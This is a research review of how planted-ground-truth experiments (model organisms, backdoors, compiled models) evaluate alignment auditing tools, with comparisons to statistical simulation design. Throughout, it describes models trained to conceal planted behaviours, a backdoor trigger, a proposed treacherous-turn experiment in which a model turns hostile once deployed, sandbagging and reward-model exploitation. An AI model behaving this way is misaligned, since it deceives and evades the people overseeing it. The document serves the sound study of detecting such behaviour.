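# Standards for Planted-Ground-Truth Experiments in Alignment Research

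## What planted-ground-truth experiments are

A planted-ground-truth experiment tests a research method on an AI model that the experimenters have given a property the method should find. The design is common in alignment research, the field that works on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. For example, a team might train a language model to flatter its users, give it to investigators who do not know about the training, and count how often they discover the flattery. The flattery is the planted ground truth. Because the experimenters put it there, they can score the investigators' answers against it.

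With an ordinary model, researchers have no such fact to check against. Developers design the training process, which sets the network's weights, but nobody writes down the goals or mechanisms that result. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers in almost all cases do not understand those mechanisms. So if a new tool for finding hidden goals turns up nothing, researchers cannot tell whether the model has none or the tool missed them.

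Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss this problem for deception detectors in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. To evaluate a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label deceptive or honest, and they argue that such examples are lacking. One of their cases is a model that another team trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The finished model described disfavoured applicants in more critical language. This could be planned concealment or a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities. Researchers can't tell which from the transcripts alone, so they can't tell whether a detector that flags them as deceptive is correct.

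Judging an interpretation by its plausibility is a poor substitute for checking it against a known answer. Sharkey and colleagues describe a case in which human annotators gave very different meanings to the same directions in a model's internal space, depending on which texts they had looked at. Each interpretation presumably seemed sensible to the person who made it.

### Three kinds of planted truth

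Researchers most often plant an installed behaviour, which is a behaviour that training was meant to put into the model. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The result is a model organism, a model deliberately trained to show a behaviour so that researchers can study the behaviour or the methods for finding it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a publicly available language model. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and further training made the models much less likely to reveal the behaviour when asked. An investigator agent, which is a language model with tools, examines each organism and then makes ten guesses about its behaviour. Because the planted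 behaviour is known in advance, a separate model can check whether any guess matches it. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and in 58.0% with the best tool.

A backdoor is an installed behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. The developers of Gaperon-8B planted a harmless one while training the model from scratch. Three Latin words, which the model processes as nine tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), switch its output from English to French. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) measured a success rate of 98.9%. When they shuffled the words, four of the five other orders still worked at least 96% of the time, while the complete reversal worked 69.8% of the time. The model therefore learned a broader trigger than the exact phrase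 its developers chose.

In a compiled model, the planted truth is the mechanism itself. A compiler computes the network's weights from a written program, without any training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiled a program that reports, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". One layer of the network marks which tokens are "x", and the next layer averages those marks over the positions so far. The other two layers, including the last, do nothing. Researchers can therefore check the output of an interpretability method (one that tries to explain how a network computes its output) against the known role of each layer, and an explanation that includes the last layer in the computation is wrong.

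### Access and tools

Investigators are given different levels of access to a model. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs. They include plain questioning and prefilling, where the investigator writes the opening words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. White-box methods also read or change the model's internals, chiefly its activations, which are the numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes a text. Unlike the weights, activations change from one text to the next.

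Five white-box tools recur in this literature. One is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled activations to predict some property of the text, such as its language. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes on 30 pairs of French and English sentences. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer, but they classified the triggered text as English through much of the middle and later part of the network. Corrupting the activations at the final position in those layers stopped the switch to French, which showed that the trigger's signal was present there. Researchers who didn't know about the backdoor would have found the probe results reassuring.

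The logit lens applies the model's final output step to activations from a middle layer, which shows the words the model would rank highest if it stopped there. A sparse autoencoder represents activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, in the hope that a person can recognise what each feature stands for. Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model writes, to see how the output changes.

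An activation oracle is a second language model, fine-tuned to take activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tests one on 20 models that other researchers had trained to play the game Taboo. Each model hints at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that oracles are hard to evaluate because they can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone. The Taboo models reduce this problem because the secret is in the weights and never in the prompt.

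### The statistician's version

Statisticians have the same difficulty with their own methods. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of samples, but with real data nobody knows the true value. They therefore run a simulation study: an experiment that applies methods to artificial data whose true parameters the experimenter has set. The standard tutorial is by Morris, White and Crowther (2019), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, and one of its examples is small enough to give whole. A computer draws 30 numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. From their average x̄ and standard deviation s it computes the usual interval,

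x̄ ± 2.045 · s/√30,

and records whether 0 lies inside. It does this 30,000 times. The interval covered the true mean in 95.0% of repetitions, with a Monte Carlo standard error of 0.1 percentage points. That second figure is the uncertainty that comes from running a finite number of repetitions.

Theory already gives 95% for this case, so the exercise mainly checks the code. Simulation is more useful when a method's assumptions fail or the data are messy, because the answer often can't be derived algebraically. This is nearly always the case for tools that audit language models.

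Morris and colleagues organise such a study under five headings, abbreviated ADEMP: aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods and performance measures. No published standard appears to apply ADEMP to alignment experiments. The counterparts below are an imperfect analogy.

A simulation study can aim to show that a method works in some setting, or to push the method until it fails. Both aims are useful, but they need different test cases. Experiments on planted models involve the same choice. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) has a narrow stated aim, which is to find out whether white-box tools help an investigator predict a model's decisions better than black-box access alone.

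In statistics, a **data-generating mechanism** is the procedure that turns random numbers into a dataset. In planted-ground-truth experiments, its counterpart is the procedure that produces the models. Most of that procedure is the training recipe, which consists of the data, objective and starting model used to install a behaviour. For example, Zhong and colleagues sample a rule for making a decision, such as whether to buy a car, based on one to four of ten input fields, such as the car's colour and year. They then fine-tune a small language model on 100,000 examples of the rule. Repeating this gave them 720 models.

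Morris and colleagues advise varying the factors of the mechanism in combination, since changing them one at a time hides interactions. Sheshadri and colleagues did this with 56 models, combining 14 behaviours with two ways of installing them and two ways of training against disclosure. They found an interaction between how a behaviour was installed and how much white-box tools helped. Among models that had learned their behaviour from written documents about it and had the weaker training against disclosure, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Among models that had learned from example conversations, the tools made almost no difference. A study that used only one training recipe would have reported one of these results as general.

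**Estimands.** An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. It needs to be exact because two methods can seem to compete when they are estimating different quantities. The tutorial's example is a pair of analyses of a clinical trial, one adjusted for a patient characteristic and one not. They give different odds ratios, but both can be unbiased because the two true values differ. With planted models, the estimand is the planted fact, in the form the method must recover. Zhong and colleagues use two forms, the model's decisions on inputs the investigator has not seen and the list of fields the rule depends on. A tool could find the right fields and still predict the decisions badly because it has the thresholds wrong.

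A comparison of methods should include every serious contender and run them all on the same datasets, so that chance affects each alike. Zhong and colleagues give every investigator the same ten questions and answers from each model, either alone or with the output of one tool. When the models' training included truthful explanations of their decisions, eliciting those explanations, a black-box method, worked at least as well as every white-box tool. When explanations were absent or misleading, the best white-box tools, which trace how strongly each input field affects the output, added 3 to 5 percentage points.

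The tutorial also distinguishes a method from the procedure an analyst follows when using it. If a statistical model fails to fit, a real analyst tries another, and a study may evaluate either the first model or the whole sequence. The same distinction arose for Sheshadri and colleagues, who found that tools that surfaced good evidence in isolation failed to help the agent using them, so a success rate from such an experiment measures the tool and the agent together.

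**Performance measures.** Statisticians measure bias, coverage, and how often a test raises a false alarm or misses a real effect. Experiments on planted models report success rates or accuracy, and their equivalent of the false-alarm rate is how often a tool "finds" something in a model where nobody planted anything. One measure is seldom enough. In the tutorial's main worked example, an analysis of simulated survival times makes a wrong assumption about how risk changes over time. Its estimates of the treatment effect are off by about 10%, but its 95% intervals are wider than they need to be and contain the true value 96.0% of the time, so checking only coverage would miss the problem.

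### What the review of practice found

Statisticians are often careless with simulation studies, despite a long literature on them. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 articles with simulation studies from the 2015 volume of *Statistics in Medicine*. Ninety-three did not mention the Monte Carlo standard error of their results. Of the 87 that reported the number of repetitions, only four gave a reason for it, and one of those reasons was mainly to keep computing time reasonable. Of the 64 that set out to estimate a quantity, 13 never stated what the quantity was. Of the 97 that generated data from a parametric model, 69 chose the parameter values without reference to real data.

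The review covered one volume of one journal, and its three reviewers also advocated the remedy. But the faults are mostly omissions that anyone can count, and with 100 articles the standard error on each percentage is at most five points. The articles came from professional statisticians, whose subject is uncertainty, so a younger field with more expensive experiments is unlikely to do better without trying.

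### Where the analogy breaks

A simulation's code can set a mean to exactly 0, but training may fail to install a behaviour, so researchers have to measure whether the planted "truth" is there. The basic measurement is the expression rate, the share of responses to relevant prompts in which the installed behaviour appears. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that followed the planted rule on more than 95% of validation examples, so the rule may still not explain some decisions. They also do not claim that the models represent the rule internally as a decision tree. For a backdoor, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, ask for the expression rate both with and without the trigger, because a model may have learned to produce the target output regardless.

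Statistics has a milder form of this problem. Sometimes the quantity of interest does not appear in the code that generates the data, and the experimenter has to estimate it from a separate simulation. Nine of the 74 studies in the review did this. Morris and colleagues accept the practice provided the separate simulation is large enough to make its error negligible. The same condition seems right for planted models, where the error in the estimated expression rate should be much smaller than the differences between methods that experimenters hope to detect.

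More measurement does not help with every label, though. Smith and colleagues discuss a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. They think the model is more likely executing a trained response than trying to make Alice believe something false. Planting the behaviour does not establish that the model intends to deceive, so it doesn't provide ground truth for testing a detector of intentions either.

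Compiled models avoid this difficulty because their mechanism is true by construction, just as the mean set in a simulation is. But Lindner and colleagues note that their models are not necessarily realistic. Each variable in the program gets its own reserved part of the network, and there is no reason to expect trained networks to be arranged this way.

Model organisms also differ from statistical simulations in how much work each one takes. van Kesteren (2025), in *Tidy simulation*, gives an example with four varying factors and 500 repetitions of each combination, and calls it small at 352,000 simulations. A statistician whose results are too noisy can run more repetitions. Each new model organism needs its own training run and its own checks, so Sheshadri and colleagues have 56 models, and the 720 of Zhong and colleagues were feasible partly because they chose a language model small enough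 for fast iteration. Researchers also reuse one another's organisms, as Karvonen and colleagues did with the Taboo models, whereas a statistician can draw fresh data for every study.

The last difference is in what the test cases represent. A careful simulation study can take its settings from real cases. The best example in the review took them from 14,886 meta-analyses performed by medical researchers. An alignment experiment also has a target population, the real models it is meant to support a conclusion about, but some of those models may not exist yet. If the worry is a future system that deceives strategically, researchers have no set of such systems to copy settings from. Wang and colleagues observe that evaluations on model organisms rest on an implicit assumption that the organisms are representative enough of deployed models for the findings to generalise.

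Zhong and colleagues offer a partial answer to this problem. Their models are simple and favourable to the investigator, so a tool that struggles on them is unlikely to cope with a real audit. This argument holds only if the planted model is easier than a real one in every way that matters to the tool, and there is some evidence that it is not. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the same organisms with a gentler recipe that did less damage to their general abilities. The more an organism's abilities recovered, the more the logit lens tended to improve at recovering its planted rule. This is a correlation for a single tool, but the logit lens was one of the tools that had shown no reliable benefit on the original models, and the damage may explain part of that failure.

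## Stating the claim and the models it is about

The same planted model can be good evidence for one claim and no evidence for another, so researchers need to decide which claim they are testing before they build the model. For example, Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned one of the *AuditBench* organisms on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations of an AI system called PRISM-4, in which the system expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. They then trained the organism not to admit to behaving this way. An investigator agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat access, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle.

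### Four claims

This model organism shows that a large language model can have a political bias that it rarely admits to. One model is enough to support a possibility claim (that a failure can occur), however it acquired the bias, provided the researchers have checked that the bias is there.

An emergence claim holds that a realistic training process produces the failure. The organism provides no evidence for this, because no company is likely to train a chatbot on thousands of documents describing its own hidden bias. To support an emergence claim, researchers have to start from a process that developers use or might use, and check whether the failure appears when they are not trying to produce it.

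A worst-case claim is that a method works on a case at least as hard as the real one, and so should work on the real one too. The organism can be as artificial as the researchers like, but they need a reason to think it is at least as hard as the real case. The oracle's 14 successes out of 16 would be reassuring only if biases in real models were no harder to find than the planted one.

A rate claim is a claim that a method succeeds a certain proportion of the time on models of a stated kind. The 14 out of 16 is a rate for a single model, and running the agent another thousand times would only make that rate more precise. Estimating a rate for a kind of model requires describing the kind and testing a sample of models from it.

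The last two claims are easy to confuse, and some notation helps. Let s(m) be the probability that the method succeeds on model m. Testing a planted model p gives an estimate of s(p). The worst-case claim adds that

s(r) ≥ s(p) for every real model r in the target population,

while the rate claim is about the average of s(m) over that population. A method could satisfy the inequality and still have an average far above s(p), so a worst-case experiment gives a floor and is a poor estimate of typical performance.

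### The original case for model organisms

Anthropic's *Model Organisms of Misalignment* made an influential argument in 2023 for planting failures in models. The researchers had almost no strong empirical evidence about the failures that worried them most, in which an AI system deceives the people who train or operate it. A model that deceives well will also evade tests for deception. They therefore proposed starting with models they knew were deceptive because they had made them that way.

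Anthropic expected two benefits. The scientific benefit was that researchers could vary the training, identify which factors make a failure more likely, and test whether proposed remedies catch or remove it. The political benefit was evidence. If misalignment is a serious problem, AI companies and governments may need to accept costly restrictions, and Anthropic argued that they would do so more readily if the evidence were undeniable. It compared this to the scientific consensus on damage to the ozone layer, which made it easier to agree on the Montreal Protocol.

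These benefits call for different claims, and the proposal ranked experiments by realism. At the first and least realistic level, a model can perform the bad behaviour when researchers explicitly train or prompt it to. At the second, the behaviour appears in a setting chosen to make it likely. At the third, it appears under roughly normal training, and at the fourth, it appears even though the developers designed the training to prevent it. The first level supports a possibility claim, and the third and fourth support an emergence claim.

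One proposed experiment concerns a "treacherous turn", where a model behaves well in training and pursues another goal once deployed. Every training conversation begins with an instruction to tell the user that the AI hates them. A tag marks the conversation as training or deployment, and the prompt explains the tags. The model can reason in a private scratchpad, which the researchers remove before scoring the reply. Training rewards only replies that look helpful, harmless and honest. After training, the researchers change the tag to "deployment" and see whether the model follows the hostile instruction.

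If the model pursues the goal when the signal appears, the researchers have shown little more than a capability, since the prompt supplied both the goal and a reliable signal for when to pursue it. They planned to remove this help in stages. A later version might make the model work out whether it is in deployment, for instance from private health records that a developer would be unlikely to use for training. The amount of help a model still needs gives a rough measure of how far away the real failure is.

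This is a sensible programme, but some of its inferences are weaker than they look. Anthropic suggested that if model organisms proved hard to build, that would be evidence that alignment is easier than expected. This holds only to the extent that the researchers tried hard and competently. Anthropic did not expect standard training to remove the deception from every organism designed to have it, but suggested that if it did, treacherous turns would be less likely to arise in practice. That inference assumes that planted deception is at least as hard to remove as deception that arises by itself, which is a worst-case claim and needs separate support.

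The proposal raised the objection that planted misalignment may have a different mechanism from natural misalignment, so remedies for one might not work on the other. The reply was to plant the same behaviour in many ways and look for conclusions that hold across all of them. For example, researchers could first produce a behaviour with a prompt and then train it into the weights, so that the model shows it without a prompt. It would be encouraging if the same conclusions held for both versions, but both could still differ from natural misalignment in the same way.

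### Worst-case, natural and constructed organisms

Researchers now use "model organism" for experiments with quite different purposes. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* endorses a taxonomy that divides model organisms into worst-case, natural and constructed ones.

Researchers build worst-case organisms to stress-test safety methods. A password-locked model, for example, hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password, so researchers can test whether their methods bring the ability out. Natural organisms show how a failure could arise. Researchers make a plausible change to a training process and observe the result, as when they fine-tuned models on narrowly harmful data and found that the models behaved badly in unrelated areas too. With constructed organisms, researchers try to build the feared system directly, for example by training a model on a specification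 containing instructions to scheme. Nobody would train a product this way, but researchers hope the finished model behaves as a real schemer would.

Worst-case and constructed organisms can look alike because researchers train both directly for the property they want. Being too easy to catch is a defect only in a worst-case organism, while unrealistic behavior is a defect only in a constructed one. Because a constructed organism's training is artificial, confidence in it should come from several independently built versions that behave alike.

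A competing proposal takes its terms from biology, where a model organism is an ordinary species, such as the mouse, that scientists have studied closely. Biologists have other words for animals they have altered. A knockout has one gene disabled to show what the gene does, and a disease model reliably develops something like a human disease. Under this proposal, only normally trained models would be model organisms. A model that skipped a stage of training, such as the one that teaches it to refuse harmful requests, would be a knockout, and a model with a planted behaviour would be a "trait model" or "pathology model".

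The established usage will probably survive, but the comparison with disease models is also a useful warning. Mice bred for cancer typically develop it while young and healthy, whereas human patients are often old and have weaker immune systems. A treatment that works on the mouse may therefore fail in people, even though the mouse's tumour is real. Similarly, a planted behaviour can match the feared one in every transcript but have a different cause.

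### Severity and realism

Arcadia Alignment describe organisms by their qualities instead of their purpose. They start from a property P, such as sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), and consider the class of all models that have it, including models that do not exist yet. An organism is a deliberately chosen sample from this class. Researchers cannot draw at random from models nobody has built, so a standard error computed across organisms applies to the process that made them, not to the whole class.

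The first quality is severity, which is how strongly and reliably the organism shows P where it should. The second is realism, which has two parts. Training realism is whether P would emerge and persist in a plausible development process. Behavioural realism is whether the model otherwise behaves like something a company might deploy. Behavioural realism is easier to check, and the team report that many published organisms fall short of it.

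They recommend severe organisms for testing remedies and natural ones for understanding how a property arises. Severe organisms suit tests of remedies that try to remove a behaviour, since a strongly established behaviour should be harder to remove. But severity can make auditing easier, because a model that flatters everyone is easier to catch than one that rarely flatters. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent reliably identified flattery and self-promotion by ordinary chat alone, because the models showed these behaviours in ordinary replies.

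### Testing the worst-case argument

The worst-case argument requires the planted model to be harder than a real model in the respects that matter to the method. The argument is attractive because, if a method works on a harder model, it seems that nobody has to show that the planted model resembles a real one.

How hard a planted behaviour is to find depends on the tool. In one *AuditBench* behaviour, the model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. The default agent rarely found this behaviour, and no white-box tool helped. But with a black-box tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew where to look.

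Planting a behaviour can also create clues that a real case would lack. Arcadia Alignment tested smaller versions of the *AuditBench* models that had learned their behaviours from documents, without instructing them to act as PRISM-4. Of 18,584 completions, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. The team examined 300 of these and judged 41% unrelated to the prompt. About half of those also described the hidden behaviour as established fact. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training would have no such documents to repeat.

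In a reply to Arcadia Alignment, a team of independent researchers reported turning this leakage into an auditing tool. The tool collects many completions from the organism and ranks them by how much more probable the organism finds them than a trusted reference model does. An auditor given the top-ranked completions identified 73% of *AuditBench* behaviours on average, against 58.0% for the best tool in the original study. Training the organisms not to confess had made them harder to question directly, but it did not block this method. The team warned that the method's success may be weak evidence about future deceptive models. Wang and colleagues raise the same concern about white-box methods, which gain an advantage if training leaves an obvious signature in the activations.

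Critics of worst-case organisms object that researchers only hope the planted problem is harder, and that hope is a bad basis for security. Defenders reply that the aim is to have good reason to believe it is harder, and that a researcher without such a reason should not make the claim.

The reply is right about the logic, but it puts the burden on each experiment, and few are likely to meet it in full. The best reason for calling a case hard is probably that an adversary designed it. In research on AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it is hostile, one team designs the model's behaviour to defeat the safeguards and another tries to stop it. If the attackers know the safeguards and have tried seriously to beat them, the defenders have some grounds for calling the case hard. An organism trained before a tool existed gives no such grounds, because nobody optimised it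 against that tool. The taxonomy lists *AuditBench* as a worst-case suite, for example, but Sheshadri and colleagues say they do not know which of their training combinations best approximates future models, and that narrow fine-tuning may make their models easier to audit than real ones.

### How biostatisticians choose test cases

Biostatisticians also have to match the strength of a claim to the test cases behind it. *Phases of methodological research in biostatistics* (Heinze, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2022) compares developing a statistical method with testing a drug in trials. Researchers first give theoretical arguments that the method is valid. Simulations in a few settings can then justify using it with caution, and only a broad range of settings and comparisons can justify using it widely. In the last phase, researchers know when the method is the right choice and when it fails.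 In a pilot survey of four journals, few papers had reached that phase. By this standard, success on one family of model organisms justifies cautious use in similar cases.

The choice of generating mechanism depends on the claim, and statisticians have three main options.

**A parametric model** is a set of formulas from which a computer draws data. The researcher knows exactly how the data were generated, can produce as much as needed, and can set up extreme cases that are rare in real data. But the results depend on numbers the researcher picked. Sauer, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical parametric simulation studies based on real data*, measured this effect for four tests that compare two groups of patients on a seven-point outcome scale. They ran the simulation with four pairs of outcome distributions they had made up, and again with 15 pairs from trials published in the *New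 England Journal of Medicine*. The invented distributions generally had larger differences between the groups, so all four tests tended to look more powerful with them. The differences in power between the tests also changed. Some of the real treatments may have had no effect, which would partly explain why the groups in the real trials differed less.

**A model fitted to real data** has the same formulas, but its numbers are estimated from actual datasets. This makes the numbers realistic, though they may still be the wrong ones for the claim. Sauer and colleagues distinguish a realistic mechanism, which matches some real case, from a practically relevant one, which reflects the range of cases the study is about. They repeated a published comparison of tools for detecting differences in gene activity. The original took its settings from one kidney cancer dataset, which was among the least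 variable of 14 cancer datasets. Every tool did worse as variability increased, so a study using only that dataset would overestimate how well they all perform. Fitting can also be circular, because researchers who use one of the competing methods to estimate the "true" values may give that method an advantage.

**A plasmode** design resamples real data and plants only the effect. The idea has a laboratory version, in which biologists divide real tissue samples into two groups at random and add a known amount of genetic material as a positive control. Schreck, Saadati and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Plasmode Simulations*, describe the computer version. The researcher draws patients from a real dataset, with all their recorded characteristics xᵢ, and generates an artificial outcome for each. For a yes-or-no outcome the formula might be

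log[pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)] = α + τtᵢ + β·xᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of the outcome, tᵢ records whether the patient received the treatment, and τ is the planted effect. The links between age, weight, illness and everything else come from the data, so nobody has to model them.

Schreck and colleagues are more critical of plasmodes than many of the people who use them. They say the results can only apply to the population that the original sample represents, and researchers can't study extreme cases outside it. Researchers still invent the outcome formula, which favours analysis methods that resemble it and can destroy real relationships between the characteristics and the outcome. Researchers also make arbitrary choices in the resampling. For example, different teams took samples of between 1,000 and 30,000 from the same dataset of 49,653 patients, without explaining the size.

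Each design has a rough counterpart in model building. Compiled models are the closest to parametric simulation, because the researcher specifies everything. Copying the training stages and data of actual products would be the counterpart of fitting to real data. Outsiders have limited knowledge of the processes AI companies use, so Arcadia Alignment plan to construct their best guess at them.

Fine-tuned model organisms are most like plasmodes, because researchers plant one behaviour in a real language model with all its learned complexity. These models also share the plasmode's problems. The results depend on the starting model, which was Llama 3.3 70B for all the main *AuditBench* results. The planting method can favour search methods that resemble it. For example, one tool had models continue raw text from many openings written by a second model, and it succeeded in 86.6% of runs on one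 group of models that had learned their planted behaviour from documents. The starting model also has faults of its own, so an investigator may find a real fault and get no credit because nobody planted it.

Fine-tuning is worse than a plasmode in one respect. A plasmode leaves each patient's recorded characteristics exactly as they were, but fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for other things. Researchers therefore have to check that everything except the planted behaviour is unchanged.

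### A worked example

Suppose a team wants to know whether activation oracles help with auditing, and plans an experiment like *AuditBench*. The table shows a vague plan and one specific enough for another team to carry out or dispute.

| | Vague version | Usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Evaluate whether activation oracles help find hidden behaviours. | Estimate how much an activation oracle changes the success rate of a named investigator agent that already has chat access. This is a rate claim. |
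| Target population | Misaligned language models. | Chat models of about 70 billion parameters in which someone has deliberately installed one narrow behaviour by fine-tuning, and which they have trained not to disclose it. Models that became misaligned during ordinary training are excluded. |
| Estimand | How well the oracle works. | The probability that at least one of the agent's ten guesses matches the installed behaviour after 25,000 tokens of investigation, with the oracle minus without it. The average gives equal weight to each behaviour and to each of four training combinations. |

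The usable version of the claim is narrower and will disappoint some readers. But Sauer and colleagues point out that when a study doesn't specify its population, readers may assume a broader one than the evidence supports. They also advise separating the features that define the question from those chosen for convenience. Here the installed behaviour and the training against disclosure define the question. Llama and the PRISM-4 persona were chosen for convenience, and the team should explain why they expect these choices to make little difference.

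The weights in the last row can decide the result. The 6.7-point gain from white-box tools on *AuditBench* models that learned from documents appeared only with the weaker training against disclosure. With the stronger training, Sheshadri and colleagues found that the tools lowered success by 3.5 points on models that learned from documents and by 3.8 points on those that learned from conversations. With equal weights, the average effect across the four training combinations is within half a point of zero. Nobody knows how common each combination would be among real models with hidden behaviours, so the team should publish the four effects separately as well as the average.

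## Installing a behaviour by fine-tuning

The four training combinations in *AuditBench* are only a few of the ways to plant a behaviour in a language model. The choice matters because every training recipe has side effects on the model, and a tool may detect those more easily than the behaviour itself. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) installed the same three behaviours in seven ways and ran the same tools on the resulting models. One of the behaviours, a preference for Italian food whenever a conversation turns to food, is simple enough to show how each recipe works.

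### How the recipes work

The most direct way to install a behaviour is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on demonstrations of it. Researchers might pair prompts about food with replies that recommend an Italian dish, then train the model to make each token of those replies more probable given the text before it. The replies often come from another language model told to act the part. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues used a version of Claude Sonnet that rarely refuses requests, and told it to play a character called PRISM-4 that has a given behaviour and hides it. Another model invented 3,000 scenarios, including borderline ones in which the behaviour should not appear, and held a two-turn conversation with PRISM-4 about each. The team added 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the trained model would behave normally in other contexts.

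Training on synthetic documents uses news articles, reports or advertisements that describe the behaviour as a fact, instead of examples of a model performing it. For each *AuditBench* behaviour, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a fictional account of researchers discovering it in PRISM-4, with about ten key facts, and a smaller model expanded this into the 40,000 documents. This method was inspired by a two-stage recipe that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) used in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They first taught a model about errors in reward models, which score replies during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also began to exploit errors that the second stage had never rewarded.

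Document training has a drawback when the model is meant to conceal its behaviour, because the documents describe that behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, before any training against disclosure, document-trained models admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models trained on demonstrations.

Preference optimisation uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, where the preferred reply has the behaviour and the rejected reply lacks it. The usual method is direct preference optimisation, which minimises

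−log σ( β · [ log p(y⁺|x)/p₀(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)/p₀(y⁻|x) ] ).

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected replies, p is the model in training and p₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the copy. The loss falls as the model favours y⁺ over y⁻ more strongly than the copy does. If the two replies differ only in the Italian dish, their shared style and format should largely cancel out, leaving the model little to learn except the preference. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that preference optimisation kept models closer to the original than supervised fine-tuning did.

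Researchers can dilute any of these datasets by mixing in unrelated text. Szablewski and colleagues tried each of the three recipes both undiluted and mixed one-to-one with unrelated examples.

All of these are post-hoc recipes, meaning that researchers apply them to a finished model. The integrated recipe adds the behaviour during post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, instead of in a separate fine-tune. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has published data for all of these stages, one of which uses 378,301 preference pairs. Szablewski and colleagues went back to the version of the model from before that stage, had a language model rewrite some of the preferred replies about food to favour Italian dishes, and ran the stage again. They changed about 1.2% of the pairs. For the other behaviours they added new pairs, and the share never exceeded 2.5%. The result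 approximates a model whose original training data happened to encourage the behaviour. This recipe requires access to the developer's data and takes much more computation, about four hours on four high-end processors compared with about half an hour on one for a post-hoc run.

The last recipe is distillation, which needs a teacher that already has the behaviour. The teacher answers prompts about food, and a fresh student model trains on the answers. Szablewski and colleagues kept answers without Italian food, so the preference appeared in the student's training data about as often as the teacher showed it. They always used different base models for the teacher and student. This avoids subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a teacher's trait from seemingly unrelated data, such as a fondness for cats from lists of numbers.

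### What narrow training leaves behind

Most published model organisms come from narrow fine-tuning, in which nearly all the training data concern one topic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how easy it can be to recover that topic. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 10,000 samples of random web text and compared their activations in the middle layer. For each of the first five token positions j, they computed the average difference

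δ̄ⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ [ hⱼ^tuned(xᵢ) − hⱼ^original(xᵢ) ],

where N is the number of texts, xᵢ is one of them, and h is the vector of activations. None of the texts had any special connection to the fine-tuning. If training had changed the model only where its topic came up, δ̄ should have contained little of interest.

δ̄ contained the topic of the fine-tuning. The researchers translated it into words with the logit lens and with Patchscope, a related method that inserts the vector into another prompt and records what the model predicts next. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the type of organism and the model. The researchers also steered the models with δ̄ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. A model with a trained fondness for cats wrote about cat coffee, and a model trained on risky financial advice promoted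 high-growth stocks.

To test how useful these clues were, Minder and colleagues gave them to an investigator agent based on GPT-5, which could also question the models five times. A grader scored the agent's description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5, where 2 meant that it had identified the broad aim. The agent scored at least 2 on 91% of 33 organisms, which ranged from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. An agent with 50 questions but no clues did so on 39%. Scores of 4 or more, which required more detail, went to the agent with the clues on 30% of organisms and to the other agent on 1%. Even without asking any questions, the agent with the clues identified the broad aim for 82%.

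The proposed explanation is overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cake at all times, whatever the text. The team tested this by removing the change along δ̄ and leaving the rest of the fine-tuning in place:

h̃ = P·h^original + (I − P)·h^tuned, with P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ/‖δ̄‖².

P projects the activations onto δ̄. The edited models predicted their fine-tuning data less well, so the constant signal had been helping them predict it. Two of the three models also became better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the signal came from overfitting. The result for the third, Gemma 3 1B, was inconclusive because almost any such replacement disrupted the model.

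This makes the planted behaviour in some models too easy to find. There is no reason to expect a model that became deceptive during broad training to carry a constant signal about deception in its first few tokens. When Minder and colleagues applied their method to ordinary chat training, they found few traces or none. The signal from narrow fine-tuning also stood out against chat training. For five document-trained behaviours in two models, the agent did about as well when the comparison model was the base model from before chat training. Finding a planted behaviour through this signal shows that a tool can detect narrow fine-tuning.

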